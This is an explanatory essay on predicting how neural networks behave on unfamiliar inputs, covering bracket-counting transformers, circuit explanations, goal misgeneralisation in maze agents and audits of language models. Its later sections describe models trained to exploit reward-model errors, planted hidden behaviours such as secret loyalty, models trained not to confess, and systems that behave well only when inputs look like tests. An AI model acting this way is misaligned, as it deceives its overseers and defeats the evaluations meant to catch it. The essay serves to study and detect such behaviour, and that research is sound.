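Both groups studied transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. It represents each token and its position as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from some positions to others, and a small network then processes each position separately. The transformer computes its answer from the final vector at the last position.

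An attention head works like this:

1. From the vector at each position, it computes three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value.
2. To update position i, it multiplies the query at i with the key at every position j up to and including i. Each product is a score.
3. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

   a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m)

4. It sums the values in proportion to these weights and adds the result, after one more multiplication, to the vector at position i.

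If three positions have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79% of the weight, and researchers say that the head "attends" mainly to that position. The weights form the head's attention pattern, which is easy to record but doesn't show what information the values carry or what later layers do with it.

### Two rules that agree on every training string

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to label strings of round brackets as true or false. Half of the training strings were properly nested, such as "(())()", and were labeled true. The other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "(()))", and were labeled false. At least two rules fit all the training strings. The counting rule labels a string true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber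 opening ones.

The rules disagree only about strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an improper order, such as "))((())(". The training data contained no such strings.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ) | ) | ( | ( | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opened minus closed so far | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The string has four brackets of each kind, so the counting rule labels it true. The running total is below zero at positions 1, 2, 3 and 7, so the nesting rule labels it false.

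The 270 networks had one, two or three layers and two or four heads per layer. They also differed in weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), random starting parameters and the order of the training examples. All of them labelled at least 99% of new strings of the familiar kinds correctly. On 1,000 strings of the unfamiliar kind, 66 networks labelled every string true, as the counting rule does. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of the strings, roughly as the nesting rule would, but only three rejected all of them. Changing only the random starting parameters or the order of the examples could shift the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points.

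Someone who knew the training data perfectly could not have predicted which rule a given network would follow. The 270 networks are a real example of the same problem as the two imaginary birds, which ate the same ancestral berries but would treat a new hybrid differently.

Eighteen networks followed neither rule on unfamiliar strings, instead labelling a string true if it began with an opening bracket and false otherwise. None of them labelled familiar strings this way, since they would have got only about three quarters of them right. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay. Many other one-layer networks seemed to pass through the same stage during training, so Li and colleagues suspect that a leftover from early training remains in the 18 and affects their answers only on unfamiliar inputs. If so, observing how the finished networks labelled familiar strings would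 not have revealed it.

### A forecast from familiar strings

Li and colleagues looked for signs of the rule in the attention patterns on familiar strings. These networks give their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so the relevant weights are those that each head assigns to the brackets from that marker. A position is a violation if the running total there is negative, as it is at positions 1, 2, 3 and 7 in the string above. A head that gave each of those positions a weight of 0.2 and each of the other four 0.05 would separate the violations from the rest, and so would a head that did the reverse. The researchers classed a head as hierarchical if it did either on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. Many familiar strings contain violations, because the running total can also go below zero in a string with unequal numbers of opening and closing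 brackets.

A network that only counts brackets does not need to distinguish these positions. The researchers therefore expected networks with a hierarchical head to follow the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the rule, meaning they rejected more than half of the strings. The reverse was less reliable, since about a third of the networks that followed the rule had no hierarchical head.

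A high success rate may just mean that most of the networks follow nesting. A fairer measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that the forecaster gives a higher score to a randomly chosen network that follows nesting than to a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The researchers fitted three forecasting methods on some of the 270 networks and tested them on others.

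| What the forecaster uses | AUROC, new networks with familiar settings | AUROC, new networks with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings alone gave the best forecast when the forecaster had already seen other networks with the same settings, much as an animal's tastes can be predicted from those of its close relatives. When the researchers held back every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, the settings became nearly useless, while the attention patterns still helped somewhat. Attention patterns also helped predict differences among networks with the same depth and weight decay. In every such group of deeper networks whose behaviour varied, those with hierarchical heads tended to reject more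 of the unfamiliar strings.

The middle row gives reason to doubt that the forecast succeeded because the researchers understood the heads. The five statistics include the largest weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. They are defined without reference to nesting, yet they predicted the rule at least as well as the hierarchical heads did. The network's internal computation evidently contains information about how it will respond to unfamiliar strings, but here a forecaster could extract that information without interpreting anything.

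### The same test with English questions

The second experiment used 79 language models, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters. They learned to turn statements into yes/no questions, such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" Two rules fit all the training sentences. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The first gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", and the second gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

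All 79 models perfectly formed the type of question they were trained on. Their settings were identical, and they differed essentially only in their random starting parameters and the order of their training data, so a forecaster couldn't use the settings to predict how the models would differ on unfamiliar sentences. Li and colleagues looked in the first three layers for an attention head that placed more than 20% of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary just before the model began its question. The head had to do this in at least 80% of the familiar sentences. Fifty-nine models had such a head, and 76% of them mostly used the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences. Of the models that used this rule, 85% had such a head.

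Those percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 models used the main-clause rule. Predicting that rule for every model would therefore have been right 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for predictions based on the head. The AUROC of 0.76 makes the method look better, but the forecast is clearly weaker than the one for brackets.

The reason it works is also less clear. In the familiar sentences, the main clause's auxiliary always comes first, so a head that attends to it could be picking out the first auxiliary, which is what the wrong rule requires. The brackets allowed a more informative pattern, because violations are not obviously useful to a counting network.

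### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Attention patterns on familiar strings did not always persist on unfamiliar ones. Most hierarchical heads in the bracket networks were what the researchers call sign-matching heads. These attend to violations when a string's running total ends below zero and to non-violations otherwise. Every unfamiliar string ends at exactly zero, so the sign-matching heads should have attended to non-violations, but a quarter of them consistently attended to violations. Predictions of the heads' own behaviour would have been wrong for that quarter, even though the heads' presence was informative about the network's answer.

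In an ablation test, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions, which destroys the attention pattern and leaves the rest of the network alone. This weakened the nesting rule in networks whose heads attended to violations in the unfamiliar strings, as expected if those heads helped carry it out. But it strengthened the rule in networks whose heads were sign-matching on those strings. Sign-matching heads therefore interfered with nesting, even though they predicted that a network would follow it just as well as the other type did. Disabling one head at a time had the same effects, but weaker.

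A component can be a good sign of a behavior without causing it, just as large brakes are a good sign that a car is fast but don't make it go faster. The researchers suggest that sign-matching heads may be by-products of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

The reversal appeared when the researchers sorted heads by their behavior on the unfamiliar strings, but a forecaster would know only how the heads behaved on familiar strings. When the researchers sorted heads by their behavior on familiar strings, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. The heads that switched may account for some of the difference. The experiment therefore shows that a head can predict a rule without supporting it, but not that the forecast relied mostly on such heads. In the language models, disabling the predictive heads changed the choice of rule by less than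 one percentage point on average.

The effects of ablation on familiar inputs poorly predicted its effects on unfamiliar ones. In the bracket networks, spreading attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often greatly changed the answers to unfamiliar strings. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24, which may be low partly because the effects on familiar strings were so small that they varied little. Li and colleagues suspect that backup mechanisms in the networks make up for the damage on familiar strings but become unreliable on others. If so, a researcher who disables a part and sees no change on familiar inputs may wrongly conclude that it also does nothing on the unfamiliar inputs they want to make forecasts about.

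### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Huang and colleagues tried to tell a single large language model's correct answers from its wrong ones after changing the inputs in ways that should not matter. In most experiments the model was Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their methods start from a simple description, taken from earlier interpretability research, of how the model solves a task when it succeeds.

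One of the tasks is to name the person who appears only once in a text such as "Alice and Bob were working at the station. Bob decided to give a book to". According to the description, the model works out whether the unrepeated name came first or second and then retrieves the name in that place. The place is an intermediate variable, and here its value is "first". The researchers locate the variable by searching for a set of directions in the model's vectors that behaves as the variable should. If h is the vector for one prompt, h′ the vector for another and P the projection onto those directions, they replace h with

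h + P(h′ − h)

This replaces the variable's value in the first prompt with its value from the second and leaves everything else unchanged. The directions are the right ones if the model then answers the first prompt as the description implies.

Counterfactual simulation then checks an answer to an unfamiliar prompt, for example one that names two Chinese poets, Li Bai and Du Fu, and repeats Li Bai:

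1. The model answers "Du Fu", the name in second place.
2. The researchers copy the variable from this prompt into the prompt about Alice and Bob, which the model normally answers correctly with "Alice".
3. If the model has represented the place properly, the copied value is "second" and the answer changes to "Bob".
4. They repeat this with several other prompts. The more often the answer changes as it should, the more likely they judge "Du Fu" to be correct.

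If the results are mixed, the answer probably didn't come from the usual mechanism, and the method predicts an error. Value probing is an alternative that takes less computation. The researchers train a linear classifier on familiar prompts to read "first" or "second" from the same directions. They predict a correct answer when the classifier gives either value a probability of 99%, and a wrong one when it splits the probability almost evenly.

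They changed the inputs to each of five tasks in two ways. The table shows one of these changes per task and compares counterfactual simulation with the best method that ignores the mechanism, which is either the model's confidence in its own words or a classifier trained on internal vectors chosen without regard to what they do. AUC-ROC is now the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

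| Task | Change to the input | Counterfactual simulation | Best method that ignores the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification: name the person who appears once | Chinese names | 0.997 | 0.767 |
| PriceTag: say whether a price lies between two others | Different currency sign | 0.856 | 0.631 |
| RAVEL: name the country a city is in | Examples all from Suriname | 0.931 | 0.858 |
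| MMLU: answer multiple-choice exam questions | An extra option saying that A is correct | 0.810 | 0.770 |
| UnlearnHP: obey an order to reveal nothing about Harry Potter | Reworded question | 0.772 | 0.739 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 13.84% in AUC-ROC over earlier baselines. The gains varied widely between tasks and were biggest where the model follows something like an algorithm that researchers already understood. The gain was small on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and for which the description of the mechanism is little more than that the model picks one of the listed options. On unaltered MMLU questions, the model's confidence was a better predictor than counterfactual simulation (0.810 against 0.785). Value probing usually did worse than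 counterfactual simulation, scoring only 0.611 for the Chinese names.

The case for using the mechanism is that counterfactual simulation holds up better than the model's confidence as inputs become less familiar. In the city task, the researchers put two worked examples from a single country before each question. With examples from Vietnam, confidence had an AUC-ROC of 0.903 and counterfactual simulation had 0.932. With examples from Suriname, which led to many more errors, confidence fell to 0.693 while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

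Both methods use the model's internal state while it processes the unfamiliar prompt, and counterfactual simulation also needs the answer, so neither is strictly a forecast. They predict whether the answer is right, but not what the model will answer if it is wrong. That would still help a hospital decide which machine-written summaries to check. Li and colleagues attempted something closer to predicting the frog's strike at the bulb. They named the rule a network would follow without running it on any unfamiliar strings.

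### Does a forecaster need to know the causes?

Huang and colleagues argue that only the features a model uses to produce its answers reliably predict its behaviour. Many parts of the model's internal state distinguished right from wrong answers on familiar inputs. Few still did so after the inputs changed, and these were the parts that causally affected the answer. Li and colleagues reply that a forecaster can use any traces a rule leaves in the network, whether or not those traces help implement the rule. They compare this with genetics, where researchers can use a correlation between red hair and the effect of painkillers without first editing any genes.

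The two positions conflict as general advice, but the experiments behind them are compatible. Huang and colleagues compared many inputs to one model, and a feature that merely accompanies correct answers on familiar inputs may stop doing so when the inputs change. Li and colleagues compared many models on the same familiar strings. Their sign has to stay correlated with the rule from one network to the next, which a by-product of learning the rule could do.

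Establishing a correlation across models requires many similar models whose behaviour on the unfamiliar inputs is already known. Training 270 networks with at most 153,000 parameters each takes little compute, but no company trains 270 versions of its largest model. Huang and colleagues' method needs only one model, but someone must already have worked out how that model does the task.

Even a representation that affects a model's answer may not predict whether that answer is correct. Huang and colleagues found representations in earlier layers that strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of its correctness. They think the model computes these early results properly even when it goes wrong later. Recordings from a turtle's retina have a similar limitation. A hatchling needs its retina to find the sea, but its retinal sensitivity isn't enough to predict which lamp it will crawl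 to.

An experiment could test both sides of the dispute on the same errors. Most of the bracket networks rejected some unfamiliar strings and accepted others. Researchers could try to predict each network's individual errors, first from heads whose ablation changes the answers and then from heads that only correlate with the rule. If the first kind predicted errors better within a network and the second kind did just as well between networks, each group would be right about the problem it studies.

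### Explanations that did not carry over

Earlier researchers had found that an explanation of a network can fit familiar inputs and fail on others. A common way to understand an attention head is to reduce its queries and keys to a few dimensions, plot them and interpret the plot. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this practice by putting the reduced vectors back into the network and checking whether it still gave the same answers.

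Researchers trained two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. On familiar arrangements of brackets, reducing the second layer's queries and keys to four dimensions barely changed the network's predictions. On new arrangements, the original network remained almost perfect, while the simplified one often gave different answers. Anyone who forecast from the simplified version would have underestimated the network. Another simplification, in which the attention head attends only to the highest-scoring position, would have led to a slight overestimate when the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. It did slightly better there than the original, which was right about 75% of the time.

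Larger networks trained on Java code showed similar gaps when Friedman and colleagues tested them on other programming languages. The gaps were largest for predictions that depend on one exact feature, such as matching a bracket, and smaller when several nearby clues pointed to the same character.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests why this happens. One of its networks had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping only the two largest dimensions of variation preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. A simplification that keeps only the largest variation can therefore discard information needed to predict the network's answer to an unfamiliar input.

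*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the best-known explanation of a language model's behaviour, described how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". A circuit, meaning a set of attention heads and the connections between them, finds the names, suppresses any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left. If Mary's name is repeated too, the circuit should have no name left to output. The researchers used their knowledge of the circuit to write prompts like this, and the model did perform worse on them. But they acknowledged that someone could have found such simple prompts without knowing about the circuit.

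The model performed much better than the description implies. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) measured the difference between the log probabilities of the right name and the wrong one for both the whole model and the isolated circuit.

| Prompt | What the description implies | Whole model | Isolated circuit |
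|---|---|---|---|
| Only John appears twice | Right answer | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| John and Mary both appear twice | No clear answer | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| John appears twice, Mary three times | Wrong answer | 1.23 | 3.17 |

A difference of 2.12 means that the model assigns the right name about eight times the probability of the wrong one. Even in the last row, where suppressing the most repeated name would produce "John", the model assigns "Mary" more than three times the probability of "John".

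The isolated circuit did even better than the whole model, but Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit, which is to replace every signal outside it with its average value. In the original prompts only John's name is repeated, so the circuit includes the connections that carry information about the second "John" but none that could do so for a second "Mary". When both names are repeated, the isolated circuit still receives information only about John, so it suppresses the right name every time. In the whole model, one of the suppression heads divides its attention between the two names.

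For the altered prompts, the list of heads in the original circuit was more accurate than the three-step description of what they do. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits for these prompts, they found all the original heads, with some extra connections. A forecaster could therefore have correctly predicted which heads would take part, but would have gotten the answer wrong by relying on the three-step description.

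Researchers still use this task because the model sometimes fails at it. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small answers 79.7% of ordinary prompts correctly. The three-step description gives the right answer to every prompt, so researchers can't use it to predict which fifth the model will get wrong. In counterfactual simulation, they make use of this limitation by treating the description as an account of how the model succeeds and looking for answers that don't fit it.

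In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe another failure, involving sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that break a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In 2024, researchers using chat-format text found a feature connected with refusing requests, but the finding did not carry over to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues argue that an interpretation should be open to refutation, reproducible and able to predict behaviour. They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three requirements, and that attention patterns meet none. The bracket experiments suggest that this judgement is too harsh about prediction, at least for small networks when there are many others to compare.

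### Tests of 2026

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used their knowledge of a mechanism to make a model fail. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. If each line holds 80 characters, the current one has 74, and the next word with its space needs eight, the model should start a new line. The task is difficult because the model receives tokens rather than individual characters and has to work out how long each one is.

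The mechanism for breaking lines has three stages. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the running count as a point on a curve in its internal space. Attention heads then transform this curve so that the model can estimate how much room remains on the line. Finally, the model combines that estimate with others so that a linear boundary separates "break the line" from "carry on". Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the internal representations. They also found character sequences that disrupt the counting, which they call "visual illusions".

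According to Li and colleagues, the illusion was a specific failure that researchers proposed after inspecting attention patterns, so it is a forecast in the direction that matters most for safety. Someone judging by resemblance would have little reason to expect a few ordinary characters to disturb a count of line length. But almost any strange insertion might distract the model a little, so the fair comparison is with other odd sequences chosen without looking inside it. The researchers had also tested the causal role of the mechanism that produces these attention patterns, so the example supports Huang and colleagues' side of the argument as much as the other.

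A larger test is under way on mathematics. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which entrants receive a problem, a model that solved it and a type of alteration, and must predict whether the model will still be right when the problem is changed in that way. For a triangle problem, for example, the organisers can generate new versions with different side lengths and calculate each correct answer automatically. The collection has 180 olympiad-level problems, of which the organisers reserve 30 for the final test. They plan to include at least eight models, which would give about 240 combinations of problem and model.

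Baseline methods have modest accuracy. On a sample of problems and one model with eight billion parameters, a classifier that used the model's internal state at the last input token was correct 58.37% of the time at best, against 50% for guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasons reached 69.23%. Both figures are uncertain by several percentage points, so the second method may not be more accurate.

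Entrants may use the models' internal states, their output probabilities or any other statistic, so a winning entry would not by itself show that interpretability helps. To show that, a method based on internal computation would have to beat the best method based on confidence, on problems new to both. It would have to win by a clear margin, because the final test has only 30 problems. The organisers plan to publish the results in December 2026.

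## Predicting what a neural network will pursue

Entrants in the mathematics competition have to predict whether a model's answer will be right, much as Huang and colleagues did, while Li and colleagues predicted which of two rules a network would follow. But someone about to let an AI system run a company's accounts needs to know what the system will do once it can move money with nobody checking, an option it may never have had before. Its accuracy at bookkeeping is little help in predicting this, because it could use the same skill to empty the accounts.

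Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) make a similar distinction in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In unfamiliar surroundings, a network may lose its skills and do nothing sensible, or it may keep them and competently pursue something other than what its developers rewarded. The researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralisation and think it might be more dangerous than the first, since a capable system can bring about much worse outcomes.

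### Options that nobody can offer in a test

A researcher can find out how a network labels an odd string of brackets by typing in the string, but she can't hand a model control of a power grid to find out what it would do. She can describe the grid and ask, or build a simulation, but either way the model receives a different input from the one she cares about. Even people, who have some experience of spending money, are often wrong about what they would do with a lottery win. Other options, like the new foods in the ice cream argument, can't be described yet because nobody has invented them.

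A simulation is closer to the real situation than a question is, but it may have features the real situation lacks, such as suspiciously tidy files or exactly one tempting thing to do. If a model's behaviour depends on such features, the test can mislead without anyone noticing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten systems would misuse the grid and that a simulation exposes 70% of those. A system that passes then has about a 3% chance of being one of them. But if such systems behave well whenever the input looks like a test, the chance stays at 10% after a pass.

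Looking inside the model doesn't automatically solve this, because researchers still have to record its internal state while it processes a description or simulation. The recording helps only if the computation that would determine the real choice also runs during the test, and researchers can detect it even when the output looks harmless.

### A mouse trained to find cheese in one corner

In a small artificial maze, researchers can actually present a network with every option. Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they led to reward, to train a network that controlled a mouse. The mouse was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

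*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits Evan Hubinger with proposing such a task in 2019 as a possible way to produce this kind of failure. He could propose it without knowing anything about the network's internals, because "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earn the same reward in every training maze.

But, as with the bracket networks, we can't tell from the training which of the two a network will learn. Langosco and colleagues list two conditions that are necessary for goal misgeneralisation but don't guarantee it. The training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some other target must go along with reward during training but not afterwards. They expect that networks will tend to learn targets that are simpler or that they reach more often.

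Another of their experiments was closer to offering a choice between new foods. They trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although the training had not rewarded either colour or shape over the other.

In a third game, the agent was rewarded for opening chests, which required keys. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. Keys had been scarce and valuable in training, much as sugar was for human ancestors.

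Small changes to training can matter a great deal. In a game where the agent had learned to run right and ignore a coin, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the maze, however, the mouse still used location as a guide even when the cheese had appeared over a fairly large region in training, which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising.

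### Predictions written before the results

In 2023 a team led by Alex Turner examined one of these maze networks, which has 3.5 million parameters. During its training, the cheese had appeared anywhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Before publishing the results, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, asked readers for predictions to guard against hindsight bias (*Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*). The team members also recorded their own.

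Most of the questions concern "decision squares", the forks where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, March 2023) reported the team's first results, and *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (Peli Grietzer, 2023) later checked the statistics.

| Prediction | Who made it | What the mazes showed |
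|---|---|---|
| The mouse goes to the corner unless the cheese is near, perhaps within five squares | A reader who had already talked with the team | Nearness matters, but its effect is gradual, with no cut-off |
| Straight-line distance to the cheese matters, and distance along the path does not | The same reader | Distance along the path clearly matters |
| Straight-line distance matters even after allowing for distance along the path | Turner's team | Probably, though the evidence is weak |
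| The farther the fork is from the corner, the less likely the mouse is to choose the cheese | Turner's team | The first analysis gave the opposite sign, apparently a statistical artefact |

The team's prediction that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter was risky, because a system that simply prefers earlier rewards should respond to the number of steps to the cheese, not to how close it is across a wall. Turner had proposed testing this before the project began, and the first analysis supported him. Grietzer was more cautious because the two distances are strongly correlated. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. The team's later paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), nevertheless treats the effect as robust and reports mostly consistent findings in over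 a dozen other networks.

Grietzer studied 5,239 mazes that had a decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A formula using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The most informative was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, which by itself correctly predicted 77.3% of outcomes. The reader in the table had expected the mouse's distance from the cheese to matter most.

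The team also made a mistake that is not visible in these figures. They expected the mouse to have two tendencies, one towards the cheese and one towards the corner, so they dismissed mazes where it went to neither as exceptions. They later concluded that its goals could not be reduced to those two.

### What the maze network's internals revealed

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive numbers where the cheese was and negative ones elsewhere. The team found eleven such channels by eye.

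If these channels carry only the location of the cheese, replacing their values with values from another maze should not change the mouse's behavior when the cheese is in the same place in both. When the locations differ, the mouse should act as if the cheese were where it is in the other maze. Mini and colleagues tried this in 200 mazes. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched. The prediction was broadly right, but the 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information.

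Turner then set a single number in channel 55 to a large positive value, and the mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze. This is the project's best-known result, but it isn't a forecast, because Turner had a hunch that it would work and was too eager to write it down first. Readers had disagreed about how easy such steering would be. One gave a 75% chance that no simple edit could direct the mouse to a range of places in most mazes. Another gave only 7%, but on a version of the question that didn't specify most mazes. Both were arguably partly right, since the edit works well towards the top right and less reliably elsewhere.

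A less famous test involved a better forecast. The team had recorded the network's activations in the same maze with and without cheese, and called the difference a cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector from the activations during a run, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. Grietzer suggested that the subtraction hid the cheese at one specific location. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another when the cheese is in the same location, and the team found that it did. Someone judging only by the mazes' overall resemblance would not have predicted this.

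None of this raised the 82.4% figure, which comes from measuring distances in the maze and requires no access to the network. The eleven channels show where the cheese is, which is already visible in the maze, but not whether the mouse will go there. They are also only part of the mechanism. In 13-by-13 mazes, an average measure of how reliably the mouse took the path to a chosen square was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

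One commenter asked why the team called channel 55 part of the mouse's motivation when it might simply encode where the cheese is. Turner replied that changing where the network locates the cheese is one way of changing where the mouse is drawn. The distinction hardly matters for steering the mouse, but it matters for predicting its choices, because a forecaster needs to know both what the network registers as cheese and how strongly the cheese's pull competes with the corner's. To test what the network registers as cheese, researchers could put an unfamiliar yellow object in a maze, check whether channel 55 responds to it as it does to cheese, and, before letting the mouse move, write down whether they expect it to approach the object.

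### Searching a language model for a hidden objective

Nobody can list all the choices that a language model might face, so Samuel Marks and colleagues held an exercise in 2025 in which they already knew the model's objective. They had trained the model to exploit errors in reward models, the automatic scorers that developers use in training, by giving responses it had learned these scorers overrate. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not.

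The successful teams used interpretability, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing answers, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. Their task was to explain a model that already had its objective, which is closer to retrodiction than prediction. Still, the model also exploited errors that it had learned about but never been rewarded for exploiting, which a team could have predicted from the objective but not from a list of the rewarded habits.

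In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation, in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with either sample conversations or documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

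| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that gets the target to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplies the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts of simulated scenarios | 30.9% |
| A version of the target steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

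Only the tool in the last row uses the model's internals, and the agent did worse with it than with chat alone. Other internal tools were more useful. The five internal tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, but they made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. The best tools overall did not use the model's internals.

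The simulated scenarios illustrate how much a test's results depend on which options the tester thinks of. The agent read transcripts based on 106 standard scenarios, many of them about opportunities for serious sabotage. In 41 of 64 runs with these transcripts, it noticed that a model deferred too much to users, compared with 17 without them. But it noticed a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 without them. Sheshadri and colleagues say the scenarios covered a fairly narrow set of situations.

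These results are evidence against the internal tools, but weaker evidence than the table suggests. Some tools produced accurate clues that the agent ignored or misread, and a skilled person might have used them better. The models with planted behaviours may also be unrepresentative. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) show that planting a behaviour can damage a model in other ways. Some models trained to answer only "yes" or "no" when deciding whether to buy a car, for example, could no longer explain the decision.

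Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of those car-buying models by a gentler method, which compares better and worse answers instead of only imitating good ones. They then tested nine interpretability tools on the old and new versions. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate state into the words that state makes most likely, improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most. In another collection of 19 models, it also did better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). These correlations make it risky to assume that a tool's score on models with planted behaviours will hold for ordinary ones, though they don't prove that damage hides the behaviour.

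Planting a hidden rule in a model can also make it too easy to find, since some methods leave obvious traces in the model's internal state. The rule is artificial in either case. Developers worry mostly about objectives that nobody planted, and for those, auditors have no known answer to check their findings against.

### Forecasting a change of character from training data

Early in the maze project, Turner estimated a 60% chance that similar arithmetic could quickly remove or alter a language model's values. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues developed a related technique, persona vectors, and used it to forecast how further training would change a model. To find the vector for a trait such as flattery, researchers instruct a model to show the trait, then to suppress it, and take the difference between the average activations in the two cases. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*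 (2026), for instance, combines 20 prompts with five phrasings of the instruction to get 100 responses for each persona.

To forecast the effect of a set of training examples, researchers compare each response in the set with the response the model would have given by itself:

ΔP = average of [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v

Here x is a prompt, y is the response in the training data and y′ is the model's own response. The function a gives the model's average activations over a response, and v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1. If ΔP for flattery is well above zero, the training responses lie further in the flattering direction than the model's own, which predicts that training on them will make the model more flattering.

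Researchers can calculate ΔP before training, so this is a forecast. Chen and colleagues also measured how far a model had moved along a vector after training and compared that shift with the model's new behaviour, which is retrodiction.

Forecasting how training data will change a model is only interesting when the effect is not obvious from the data, as it would be with a thousand flattering replies. In emergent misalignment, for example, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that persona vectors predict and control these shifts, and that adding or subtracting activation along the vectors causes or suppresses the bad behaviour. The vectors are therefore more than a by-product of the misbehaviour.

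The forecast describes a general tendency. It might show that a model will flatter users more, but it doesn't rank the options the model has for using a company's money. It also covers only traits for which someone has thought to make a vector. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method sometimes fails to extract a direction that researchers can recover by using the vector from a related model, so a failed extraction is poor evidence that the trait is absent. The paper leaves open whether its findings carry over to other models or survive further training.

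### Does the forecaster need to look inside?

Some interpretability researchers suspect that nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour in new situations without examining its internals. The usual reason, given by Mini and colleagues, is that a model can appear to share its developers' goals in every test and still pursue others once deployed. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

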